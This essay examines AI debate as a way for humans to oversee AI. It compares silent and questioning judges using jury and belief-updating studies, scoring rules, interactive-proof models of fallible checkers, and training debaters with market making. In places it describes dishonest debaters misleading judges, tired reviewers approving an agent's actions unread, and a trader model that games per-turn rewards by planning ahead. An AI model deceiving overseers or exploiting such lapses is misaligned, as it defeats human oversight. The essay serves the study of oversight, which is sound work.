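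If an extra round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 90 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of those judges would have stayed wrong. The rule would also make judges who were right wait, and a dishonest debater might then persuade some of them. Knowing how many correct verdicts came after one round would also help, because if a quarter of them did, early stopping would be equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The rule for changes of side needs a limit too, because a judge who switches back during the extra round would have to wait for another.

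Overconfidence probably makes early stopping worse. Under the experiment's scoring rule, a judge who is 99 percent sure expects a score of about −0.08. Each further round deducts 0.05, so even a round that was certain to reveal the answer would seem to offer a net gain of only 0.03. But when judges in the human debates reported at least 95 percent confidence, they were right only 88 percent of the time. A judge who reports 99 percent confidence but has an 88 percent chance of being right should expect a score of about −0.81. Another round could improve this judge's score by much more than the deduction, but the judge has no reason to think so. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident when they reported less than 90 percent confidence, so overconfidence was mostly a problem among those who were readiest to stop.

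A fixed number of rounds, as in the interactive debates that Khan and colleagues ran, removes this problem without silencing the judge.

### Judging after each item or only at the end

Reporting a credence every round may also change how a judge weighs the arguments. Psychologists distinguish *step-by-step* judgement, where a person gives an opinion after each item of evidence, from *end-of-sequence* judgement, where they give one opinion after seeing all of it. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) predicts how the two differ.

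In the model, people start from what they currently believe and adjust it for each new item. The size of the adjustment depends on the starting point. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, explain that the more strongly someone believes something, the more bad news lowers the belief and the less good news raises it. If *S* is the current belief and *e* is the strength of the new item, both between 0 and 1, a simple version of the rule is

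new belief = *S* + *e*(1 − *S*) for evidence in favour

new belief = *S* − *eS* for evidence against

The full model also allows people to be more sensitive to one kind of evidence than the other.

Suppose a judge starts at 50 percent and reads two items of strength 0.5, one on each side. If the favourable item comes first, the judge rises to 75 percent and then falls to 37.5. If the unfavourable item comes first, the judge falls to 25 percent and then rises to 62.5. The verdicts differ by 25 points on the same evidence, and the side that came last wins both times. Psychologists call this a *recency effect*. A judge following the rules of probability would reach the same verdict in either order.

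When two items point the same way, their order makes no difference even in the model. Each favourable item removes a fixed share of the judge's remaining doubt, so two items of strength 0.5 raise the judge's confidence from 50 to 75 percent and then to 87.5 percent.

When people judge a short series of conflicting evidence step by step, the model predicts that the latest items will have extra influence (a *recency effect*). When they judge only at the end, the prediction depends on the material. With a few simple items, people are likely to start from the first and make a single adjustment for the rest, which gives the first item extra influence (a *primacy effect*). With complex material, they tend to update as they go along even if not asked to, so the model predicts recency again. In a long series, new items gradually lose their force, which favours the early evidence whether people judge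 step by step or only at the end.

Debate transcripts are complex enough that a judge who reads silently may well be updating after every speech. If so, asking for a credence each round would only reveal updates the judge was already making.

Experiments support the prediction of recency, though not always. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when evidence conflicted, and more recency when the conflicting items differed more in value. The effect persisted even after training to help participants understand the task. Welch, Reed and Strawser tested the model on auditors of US defence contracts and found that the order of the evidence affected experienced and inexperienced auditors alike.

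The effect can be small. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2002 experiment in which mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution, and 0.75 when the prosecution came last. It also describes a study that found recency in doctors' diagnoses, and a later attempt to replicate it with the same kind of task that found no order effect. The later researchers thought one reason might be that the original study had asked for an initial judgement, which could have served as a starting point for the rest.

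Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1992) compared mock jurors who judged the evidence item by item with others who gave one overall verdict. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, those who gave one verdict were more likely to decide by building an explanation of the whole case and were more confident in the result, though that doesn't mean they were more accurate. Pennington and Hastie also found that jurors reached stronger verdicts, in the direction the evidence favored, when the evidence came in the order of a story.

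This may matter for debates about fiction, where debaters present quotations in whatever order suits them. The NYU judges saw a panel that listed all the quotations in the order they appeared in the story. This panel might have given them some of the benefit of waiting for the whole account, even though they reported a credence every round.

### Early leanings

*Predecisional distortion* is the tendency of people who already favour one side to see new information as more favourable to that side than someone without a leaning would. In 2001, Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University looked for it in mock jurors. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes their first experiment, in which 126 students read the background, opening arguments and witness affidavits of a civil case, and another 122 served as a comparison.

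The second experiment used 148 people from the jury pool at a county courthouse. HealthDay reported that about three-quarters of the students and 85 percent of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence in favour of whichever side they thought was ahead. The more confident jurors were in their current leaning, the more they distorted the evidence that came next.

For a debate judge, this would mean that an unlucky first round could skew how they read later rounds. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer opens with the better quotation. The judge moves to 65 percent for that side, then reads an ambiguous passage in the second round as further support for it. But a judge who never reports a leaning could make the same mistake. Carlson and Russo's jurors reported their leanings along the way, so the results can't show whether saying which side is ahead causes more distortion than merely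 thinking it.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites another experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and then a final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. The first verdict may have influenced the second, but a student who finds the prosecution's case weak halfway through will often still find it weak at the end, even without giving a tentative verdict.

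Asking only some people for an opinion midway can separate the two. Wojciechowski and colleagues did this in Poland with 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Everyone read summaries of the same six real criminal cases, each divided into an incriminating half and an exonerating half, in varying order. Participants rated the suspect's guilt only at the end for three of the cases, and both after the first half and at the end for the other three.

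When people rated a suspect's guilt halfway through the evidence, their final rating moved further towards the second half of the evidence. If the second half was exonerating, they ended up thinking the suspect more innocent than people who gave no rating until they had read everything. The effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), and there was no clear evidence that legal professionals were less prone to it.

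There are some reasons for caution. Participants read the booklets wherever they liked, so the researchers couldn't check that everyone followed the instructions. A follow-up with psychology students in a laboratory reproduced the effect in its first session but not in its second, three weeks later, when many of them recognised the cases.

The Polish result is the opposite of what one would expect if stating a view simply made people stick to it. But Wojciechowski and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment that does suggest this effect. In it, people who gave more intermediate judgements about a suspect were less likely to move away from their initial belief.

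Both effects could be real. The second half of each Polish case pointed clearly in one direction, so it was hard to misread, and having just committed to the opposite view may have made the contrast more striking. In a round of debate, the judge reads arguments for both sides together and can much more easily take the mixture as support for what they already think. I therefore expect distortion towards an early leaning to be the greater danger in debates, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

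People can still change their minds after stating an opinion. In the study by Carro and colleagues, all participants gave an answer before reading a debate, and their accuracy still rose. Those who started out less confident benefited more. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show whether more of them would have changed their minds if they had kept their opinions to themselves.

An early judgement can even be useful if it rests on the right material. Otgaar and colleagues describe a method for forensic experts called *linear sequential unmasking*. For example, a handwriting examiner studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting or anything else about the case. The examiner should begin with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias how they see the rest. A debate judge could do something similar by reading the verified quotations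 and reporting a credence before seeing any arguments. The debaters' choice of quotations would still bias the judge. Experts also don't always agree on what should come first. When Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony, about a third would have read the transcript of the interview before watching the recording, and nearly as many would have done the reverse.

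### Jurors who may question witnesses

Jury trials are the closest real-world test of letting a silent judge speak. Jurors in the United States normally stay silent until they deliberate, but some courts allow them to ask witnesses written questions. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) cites a national survey in which judges and lawyers reported that this happened in 15 percent of state jury trials and 11 percent of federal ones.

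Critics worry that a juror who has to think of questions may start evaluating the evidence too early, settle on a side, and then use the questions to argue for it. Judges who have let jurors ask questions are often less concerned. In a discussion published by Judicature, the federal judge David Herndon said that in his experience jurors asked only about points of evidence that needed clarifying.

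Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod ran two experiments in real courts. They randomly assigned trials to allow or forbid questions from jurors, and did the same for note-taking. *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (Heuer and Penrod, 1988) reports the first experiment, which covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) describes the second, which covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges in state and federal courts. The participants filled in questionnaires after each trial.

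In the Wisconsin experiment, letting jurors ask questions eased their doubts about the testimony but did not uncover important issues or make them more satisfied. In the national experiment, jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, and questions helped most when the law or the evidence was complex. *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (Heuer and Penrod, 1996) reviews both experiments and concludes that questions improved jurors' understanding and had no prejudicial effect, but did not help get to the truth.

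This resembles the result of Khan and colleagues' debates, where questions made no measurable difference to accuracy. But in the court experiments, nobody knew for certain which verdicts were correct, so the conclusions about truth and understanding depend heavily on what the participants believed. Jurors also asked few questions. The Jury Expert reports averages of 2.3 and 5.1 per trial, less than one per hour in court. So few questions are unlikely to do much good or harm.

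Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where a court rule lets jurors submit questions. They had recordings of the juries' deliberations and written copies of all 829 questions, so they could see more of what jurors did with them. The judges allowed witnesses to answer 76 percent of the questions. Dealing with the questions took an average of 33.6 minutes per trial, or about a minute and a half for every hour of trial.

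In almost half of the questions, jurors compared a claim with another source or standard, which the researchers call *cross-checking*. One juror asked whether a scan or X-ray had shown an injury that an expert said she could feel. Others asked whether the cars in a collision had airbags, or how an accident compared with backing into a light pole in a car park. These are sensible ways to test a witness the juror has no particular reason to trust.

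Jurors did much the same when questioning experts. Only 15 of their 257 questions concerned credentials or experience. Most were about the substance, such as other possible causes of an injury or how the expert had reached a conclusion. People who can't follow technical evidence may fall back on the speaker's credentials, and a judge of an AI debate faces a similar temptation to trust whichever side sounds more expert, so the result is encouraging.

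To test the worry about neutrality, the researchers looked for questions meant to prove a point. They classed 69 of the 829 questions (8.3 percent) as argumentative, such as those asking people who had been present why they hadn't helped. Thirty of the 50 trials had none. Ten of the argumentative questions came from a single trial, and one juror probably wrote eight of those.

Few jurors in the Arizona study, then, behaved like advocates. But a juror can ask a neutral question after privately making up their mind. The study also included only trials whose lawyers and parties consented to filming, 22 percent of those eligible. All 50 trials allowed questions, so there were no juries without questions for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence about the kinds of questions jurors ask, but it can't show how asking them changed the verdicts.

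### Order and attention in silent judges

A judge who says nothing until the end can still have these problems. Wojciechowski and colleagues found a strong recency effect overall. On a 0-to-1 guilt scale, putting the incriminating half of the evidence last raised the final rating by 0.21 among laypeople, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys, though the differences between the groups were not significant. These figures combine cases with and without a midway rating. The effect was larger when people gave a midway rating, so asking for an early opinion seems to have strengthened a bias they already had.

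The same researchers cite a 2005 experiment in which mock jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late in the trial, perhaps because they remembered it better. Rereading the first round of a written debate should reduce this part of the effect, but judges may not do it.

When debaters take turns, the second speaker may have two advantages. Their argument is fresher in the judge's mind, and they have read the first speaker's argument before writing their own. Simultaneous turns remove only the second advantage, because the judge still has to read one argument before the other. Carro and colleagues, who used simultaneous turns, therefore also made two versions of each debate, with the order of the arguments swapped.

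The NYU debates were only partly protected against the effect of speaking last. After the opening statements, Debater B always wrote second, and so had the last word in any debate longer than one round. The experimenters assigned the answers at random, which stops this order from favouring wrong answers overall, but it could still have led a judge to the wrong answer in a close debate.

Silent judges may also pay less attention. Diamond and colleagues report that trial judges who let jurors ask questions find them more attentive and involved. But taking part doesn't guarantee attention. In 38 percent of the wrong verdicts in the NYU human debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the debater with the right answer, even though those judges had a turn in each round.

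### From jurors to judges of AI debates

Most importantly, a juror who asks questions never announces a leaning, as an NYU judge does. Arizona jurors write their questions down without signing them, and the trial judge discusses them with the lawyers and may reword or refuse them. The witness hears the question but doesn't learn how likely the juror thinks it is that the plaintiff is lying. The jury research therefore offers some reassurance about letting judges ask questions, but almost none about having them report a credence every round.

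*Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar distinction in Arizona, where jurors may discuss the evidence during breaks as long as they reserve judgement about the outcome. Supporters argue that this lets jurors correct a misunderstanding before it affects how they understand the rest of the trial. Opponents fear that jurors who discuss the evidence will find it hard not to discuss who should win.

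Other differences limit the comparison. Jurors decide as a group and can challenge each other's early leanings, while most debate experiments use a single judge. Witnesses answer from what they know and are not usually skilled advocates for a side. An AI debater may be both an expert and an advocate, and could adapt its next argument to the judge's stated leaning.

Researchers could use finished debates to test separately how stating a view along the way affects the judge. Some people would report a credence after each round and others only at the end, with everyone reading the same words in the same order. The debaters would never see the answers, so any difference in accuracy would come from reporting a credence after each round. If this made judges less accurate, they could still ask questions during the debate but wait until the end to report a credence.

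## What each arrangement costs in human time

A judge who asks questions but keeps their leaning private still has to be present while the debate runs, whereas a silent judge is needed only once, when the transcript is ready. How much this matters depends on what takes up the time: reading, writing questions, waiting for answers, learning to judge, or keeping one person available from start to finish.

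### Reading, asking and waiting

Both kinds of judge have about the same amount to read. Khan and colleagues limited the arguments in a transcript to 900 words, which takes under four minutes at 250 words a minute. Reaching a verdict took longer. The study used more than a thousand hours of judges' time and collected 6,476 verdicts across all its phases. If the hours cover all of those verdicts, each took at least nine minutes on average. Judges spent the rest of that time thinking, writing the explanation that every verdict required and, in the interactive formats, asking questions.

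The interactive formats also made judges wait. The software prepared all three rounds before a silent judge opened the page, but only the first for a questioning judge. Each further round typically took 30 to 60 seconds to generate, which added one or two minutes to a debate. At the judges' pay of $35 an hour, that wait cost roughly 60 cents to $1.20. The wait was short compared with the nine minutes or more that judges took to reach a verdict, but the interactive formats produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

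Human debaters take much longer to reply. Michael and colleagues let participants take their turns whenever they logged in, and set aside hours each week for debates to run almost live. Since the debaters wrote in turn, the judge had to wait for two people in every round. In the debate about *The Cool War*, which takes a few minutes to read, about a week apparently passed between two turns, because the judge who had overlooked the mention of arms later wrote "not sure where I was mentally last week".

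Models remove most of this delay when they only have to search a story, but they may not when a question calls for new work. Michael and colleagues expect that debaters arguing about unsettled science might propose real experiments for the judge to perform, and a judge who asked for one could wait days or months for the next round.

Long waits make it harder to keep the same judge. If a silent judge falls ill before opening the finished transcript, anyone qualified can take over and no work is lost. Someone who replaces a questioning judge halfway has to read everything so far and work out why the first judge asked those questions. A questioning judge could use the waiting time to judge a second debate, but would then have to avoid confusing the two.

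Training takes a lot of time under either arrangement. Khan and colleagues gave their recruits a week of practice on 24 questions, divided equally among the four formats. A judge who only reads could skip the practice in questioning. The NYU team also held regular feedback sessions on debates that had gone wrong. Participants already had plenty of experience with debates between people when these sessions began, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters. One tip was to ask an AI for a bulleted list, which might fit more information into a reply.

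Judges can also become less useful for these experiments as they gain experience. Michael and colleagues point out that a judge should know as little as possible about the topic, but learns more about it with each debate. Debates about short stories avoid this problem because each one can use a new story. A researcher who wants hundreds of verdicts on one branch of chemistry would have to keep finding and training new judges.

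### When another round is worth the time

The NYU scoring rule, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, made judges weigh some of these costs for themselves. It rewarded a high final credence *p* in the correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each of the *t* times the judge continued. Judges don't know which answer is correct, so they have to work with the score they expect. Suppose a judge is *calibrated*, meaning that answers they hold with 80 percent confidence turn out right 80 percent of the time. If *c* is the judge's confidence in the answer they favour, the first part of the score will on average be −*H*, where

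*H* = −*c* log₂(*c*) − (1 − *c*) log₂(1 − *c*)

The judge's remaining uncertainty is 1 bit at 50 percent confidence, 0.72 at 80 percent, 0.47 at 90 percent and zero at certainty. A calibrated judge should continue the debate only if they expect the debaters to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

This means a judge who is 80 percent confident has to end the next round at about 82.4 percent. A judge at 50 percent has to reach 63 percent, because uncertainty changes very little near even odds.

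An undecided judge therefore has to think more than one round ahead. Suppose each round would raise the judge's confidence by ten points. Going from 50 to 60 percent removes only 0.03 bits of uncertainty, which is less than the penalty for the round, so a judge who considered only the next round would stop at 50 percent. But going from 60 to 70 percent removes another 0.09 bits, which makes the two rounds together worth running.

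The 82.4 percent figure needs careful reading, because calibrated judges can't expect the next round to strengthen the answer they already favour. If they did, they should favour it more strongly now. They can, however, expect to be more confident in whichever answer they favour afterwards. A more realistic round might have a 15 percent chance of lowering the judge's credence from 80 to 50 percent, and otherwise raise it to about 85. The average credence stays at 80 percent, but the round removes about 0.06 bits of uncertainty, slightly more than enough to justify the time it takes.

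That round would not make the verdict more accurate. The judge would either keep the same answer or find the two answers equally likely, and would be right 80 percent of the time with or without the round. The scoring rule rewards the judge for learning how far to trust the answer. This helps someone who can act on the doubt, for example by looking for other evidence before a major decision, but someone who has to pick one of the two answers today gains nothing from the extra time.

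The rule also deducts the same 0.05 whether a round takes five minutes or a week. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of score, and used a leaderboard to motivate them to score well. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges often stopped too early because the penalty didn't account for the time and effort of judging another round. If that effort felt like an extra penalty of 0.10, a judge at 80 percent confidence would continue only if they expected the next round to bring them to at least about 86.5 percent. Overconfidence would also make judges stop early, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

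Longer debates lowered the judge's score but not the debaters'. Penalizing debaters for length would have given those who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

### What the NYU judges got for their time

The researchers reported how long the sessions lasted and how much the judges learned. The gain per round in this table is the average rise in log₂ of the judge's credence in the correct answer.

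| Format | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Debate between AIs | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

A judge who gave each answer 50 percent and stopped at once would score −1. Only the debates between people scored higher. They were also the only sessions in which a round raised the score by more than the 0.05 deducted for it.

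Someone who only had to choose an answer would have gained a good deal from consulting a person, since judges chose the right answer in 74 percent of those consultancies, against 50 percent for a coin. Their score was low mainly because they were overconfident. The length penalty explains at most about 0.20 of it, and without the penalty they would still have averaged slightly below −1. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, since a judge who gives 99 percent to the wrong answer scores −6.6. If every judge had reported 74 percent for the answer they preferred, the average before the penalty would have been −0.83.

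Debates between people needed about a third fewer rounds than consultancies, but gave the judge only about 11 percent less to read. Two debaters together wrote an average of 1,319 characters per round, and a consultant wrote 1,004. Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. Most of the saving came from the judge having to come back, write something and wait fewer times. That matters a lot when the debaters are people who reply days later, but much less when they are models that reply within a minute.

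Of the 16 people who answered the survey by Khan and colleagues, 75 percent said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 19 percent saw no difference. The NYU judges also found consultancies with human consultants considerably harder, because they could never be sure whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Less text doesn't always mean less effort, since 56 percent of the respondents to the Khan survey found debates with longer arguments easier to judge.

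With AI debaters, the NYU judges spent 3.8 rounds on average and learned almost nothing per round. One piece of advice from the feedback sessions was to think about the scoring rule and consider stopping with low confidence if the debaters weren't providing much information. This is sensible for a judge who can leave a question open. Being able to stop also saves time, since a judge who must read a transcript of fixed length has to spend time on every round, however repetitive.

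All four formats allowed questions, so none of these figures shows whether a silent judge would have used the time better.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The scoring rule assumes that the judge understands what they read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption. In its model, a person checks a single AI's claim and sometimes gets a check wrong. They reject the claim as soon as one check fails, and accept it once a set number of checks have passed.

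Let *r* be the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, and *d* the probability that a correct check exposes a false claim. If the AI always supplies what an honest answer requires, then after *n* checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *rd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

A false claim is sure to fail a check only if the check would expose it and the person does the check properly, which happens with probability *rd*. A true claim is sure to survive only if the person makes no mistake in any of the *n* checks. Each further check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

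Suppose the person gets 99 percent of checks right. If each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, five checks bring the risk of accepting one down to

(1 − 0.99 × 0.5)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.033

or about 3 percent. A true claim passes all five with probability 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95 percent. This is a reasonable bargain for a few minutes' work.

If each check exposes a false claim only one time in 20, the person needs 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5 percent. A true claim then passes only about 55 percent of the time, because the person is as careful on each check as before but more checks make a mistake somewhere more likely.

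A review may therefore have no good length. Assume the person will tolerate a 5 percent chance of accepting a false claim and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a true one. In the first case, anything from five to ten checks meets both limits. In the second, the person needs 60 checks to meet the first limit but can make only ten without exceeding the second. A longer review wouldn't solve this, and the person would need checks that each expose more.

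The guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim also depends on how reliably the honest AI answers. If it gives an adequate answer 99 percent of the time rather than always, that minimum drops from 95 to 90 percent with five checks, and from 55 to 31 percent with 59.

Much of this problem comes from rejecting a claim at the first failed check. In practice, an organiser who thought they had found a clash in a conference schedule would look again before rejecting it. Suppose the person repeats every failed check once and rejects the claim only if it fails again, and suppose a mistake the first time makes a second one no more likely. A true claim is then rejected only if the person gets the same check wrong twice, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening for any given check. Sixty checks still bring the risk of accepting a false claim just below 5 percent, but a true claim now passes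 more than 99 percent of the time. On average, the person would do less than one extra check per true claim. Repeating a check does not help if the person misreads an entry for a reason that will mislead them again, such as a misunderstood abbreviation.

An opponent can save far more time than a second look can. When a debater who has found the flaw points to it, *d* is close to 1, and a single check leaves a 1 percent risk of accepting the false claim. This is the practical reason to let the opponent choose the small part that the judge reads. But a dishonest opponent can attack a true claim at the step where the judge is least reliable.

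A questioning judge without an opponent is closer to the second case. In a schedule with 100 requirements, a random check may have only a one in 100 chance of finding the one that fails. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates that a person who is right 90 percent of the time would need more than 300 checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5 percent. A true claim would have practically no chance of surviving that many checks. If the person made a random check in only one of every five rounds and used the rest to follow up on the conversation, they would need 1,663 rounds. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

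### Fatigue and attention

So far the person has been equally reliable on every check, but in the same model reliability can also depend on how much effort they give each check, how much they have to keep in mind, and how expert they are. If the total effort is fixed, a longer review makes a true claim less likely to survive, because it has to pass more checks and each check gets less of the person's attention.

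Suppose a reviewer starts at 99 percent reliability and loses half a percentage point to fatigue with each check. If each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, five checks leave only about a 3.4 percent risk of accepting one. But fatigue lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim from 95 to 90 percent. In a worked example from the paper, increasing the reviewer's total effort ninefold raised the longest acceptable review from four checks to ten, while the shortest stayed at two.

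Several smaller checks may still be better than one big one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares two ways, requiring the same total effort, to verify the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The example assumes that a person redoing the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8 percent of the time, which leaves a 6.2 percent risk of accepting a wrong product. Five quick randomised tests leave a 3.3 percent risk and accept a correct product at least 91 percent of the time. This advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is assumed to be. If it were half as demanding, doing it once would leave a 3.4 percent risk and accept a correct product nearly 97 percent of the time, so the single check would be at least as good.

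These formulas treat a mistake as equally dangerous to true and false claims. But a tired person may well start approving everything. True claims would then always pass, so the 55 percent figure would be far too pessimistic, but the risk from false claims would stop falling. Suppose a check exposes a false claim one time in 20. If the reviewer pays attention for 20 checks and approves the other 39 automatically, the risk stays at about 36 percent. The record would show 59 passed checks, the same as for a careful reviewer whose risk was 5 percent.

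Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time could easily fall into the habit of approving without looking closely, because most of the requests may be harmless and each approval takes only a click. A log of approvals records how often the person agreed, but not how closely they looked. Slipping in an occasional request that they ought to refuse could test their attention.

The debate experiments give a rough idea of how often judges miss things. Khan and colleagues found that the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, or about 3 percent of all the debates. In another 4 percent of the wrong verdicts (about two cases), the judge accidentally selected one answer while their explanation supported the other. Arguments that NYU judges missed contributed to wrong verdicts in about nine of 154 debates between people, or 6 percent.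 A debate contains many claims, so these rates don't directly measure how reliable each check is. They also exclude lapses that didn't lead to a wrong verdict, and they don't show whether judges missed more as they grew tired.

Taking part also uses effort that judges could have spent reading. A judge who only reads the finished debate can reread the whole transcript when something seems odd and stop for the day without making anyone wait.

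The model covers only claims that are definitely true or false. It also requires that the person's reliability never fall below some minimum, even when the AI gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse them. An average success rate from a group of volunteers wouldn't establish that minimum. The numbers for effort and difficulty are illustrative, and the paper includes no experiment with people.

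### Comparing judges for equal time

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a study that would measure some of these demands on people's time. One group would check a claim in a single pass, another would work through smaller pieces of evidence prepared in advance, and a third would get the same pieces by asking for them. Everyone would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. The difference between the second and third groups would show whether asking for evidence is worth the effort when it could have been provided upfront.

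Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of the time silent and questioning judges spend on debates. The comparison by Khan and colleagues held the number of rounds constant, which doesn't ensure that the judges spent equal time. Researchers could record how long each judge spent reading, writing and waiting, and compare the judges' accuracy under each arrangement for the same number of paid hours.

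Even a small difference in time could matter when a developer needs many verdicts. Suppose a silent judge takes nine minutes per verdict and a judge who asks questions takes 11. In ten hours, a silent judge who is right 88 percent of the time would give about 66 verdicts, 58 of them correct. The questioning judge would give only 54, which is fewer than 58 even if all of them were correct. The developer might still prefer the questioning judge if wrong verdicts did enough damage in training. For a person with one important decision to make, any real improvement in accuracy would easily justify two more minutes.

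## Training debaters against each kind of judge

Under either arrangement, training models to debate requires more verdicts than people have time to give. Even the small experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* needed about 20,000. The researchers collected training debates twice, each time running two debates on each of 1,252 questions from the reading test. Whenever the model they were training had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches and the debate continued from both, so a two-turn debate had four endings to judge. Judging all the endings at nine minutes each would have taken people about 3,000 hours, so a judge model gave the verdicts.

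### What a judge model has to imitate

A silent judge model only has to predict what a person would decide after reading the transcript. To train one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the model chose a lone consultant's answer 72 percent of the time, although consultants defend the wrong answer in half of cases. Afterwards it was more accurate, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

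A judge model that takes part must also ask the questions a person would ask. Michael and colleagues want this kind of judge for training, so that debaters learn from an exchange of several turns rather than a single score. But their experiment produced only 413 sessions, with about 1,450 rounds in all, which is not much material for learning how people question experts. Imitated questions are also harder to grade than predicted verdicts. We can check a predicted verdict against the person's, but two sensible judges may ask quite different questions, and the only way to find out whether a question was useful is to run the rest of the debate. An odd question also changes what the debaters write next, so the judge model is soon reading transcripts unlike any that people produced.

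A developer could reward the judge model for asking questions that lead to correct verdicts, instead of training it by imitation. That requires training on debates whose correct answers are known, and the skill would have to carry over to debates whose answers are unknown.

Even a judge model that takes no part in the debate may respond to it differently from a person. When Carro and colleagues tested models without assigning them any prior belief, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped a weak judge in only three of five pairings of models, because it works only when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

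### Reward at the end or at every turn

The simplest way to train a debater is to reward it according to the final verdict, but all its speeches then share one reward, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. Branching the debate into multiple endings solves this without the judge taking part while it runs. The researchers scored each speech by the judge's average final confidence across all the endings that followed from it.

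The alternative is to reward a debater each time the judge's belief moves its way. A judge who reports a credence every round supplies the numbers for this, but using them directly is risky. Suppose the judge gives a debater's answer 50 percent. The debater makes a false claim that raises this to 70, and the opponent's rebuttal then lowers it to 45. A debater paid only for changes on its own turns earns 20 points for a claim that left it worse off. If the reward also counts changes on the opponent's turns, the debater loses five points overall, as it should. In general, if *v*<sub>0</sub> is the starting credence and *v*<sub>*n*</sub> the final one,

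(*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) + (*v*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*v*<sub>*n*</sub> − *v*<sub>*n*−1</sub>) = *v*<sub>*n*</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>

so the payments add up to the final credence minus the starting one. Reward at every turn and reward at the end therefore come apart only when the developer leaves some turns out, or when the model cares more about the next payment than about the total.

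The best-known proposal for reward at every turn is *market making*, from Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020). It uses two models, which are easiest to think of as a forecaster and a trader:

1. The forecaster predicts what a person will think about the question at the end of the process.
2. The trader, which can consult the forecaster, writes an argument intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
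3. The two steps repeat until the prediction settles.

Training rewards the forecaster for matching the person's final view and the trader for the size of each change. The person reports what they believe but doesn't ask questions. After training, the developer keeps the forecaster and discards the trader.

The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose shares that pay a dollar if the answer is yes cost *p*, and a trader knows an argument that will move the probability to a higher figure, *p*′. Each dollar spent on shares brings an expected profit of

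(*p*′ − *p*) / *p*

and if the argument lowers the probability, the trader can profit by buying shares in "no" instead. The further an argument would move the price, the more it is worth. A price that stays put therefore suggests that nobody has an argument left that would move it.

Hubinger's main worry is a trader that plans ahead. Suppose the forecaster only tracks the person's current belief, which starts at 50 percent. The trader knows two facts in favour and two against, and each changes the odds by a factor of four. Revealing both favourable facts together moves the belief to 94 percent, and revealing both unfavourable ones then brings it back to 50, for a total of 88 points of movement. By alternating single facts, the trader could instead move the belief between 50 and 80 percent four times and collect 120 points. The person learns the same facts but in twice as many steps. A trader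 that cared only about its current step would prefer the 44-point move to the 30-point one, so Hubinger wants models that never plan beyond the current step. He expects this to be easier to verify than that a model plans to the end of a debate and no further.

A good forecaster would also reduce the problem. If it expected all four facts, it would stay at 50 percent throughout and the trader would earn nothing. Similarly, a false claim should barely move its forecast if the next argument will refute it. Training could therefore reward debaters at every turn without rewarding bluffs, by basing the reward on a prediction of the final verdict rather than on the judge's current belief. Michael and colleagues propose this for debate and note that it closely resembles market making.

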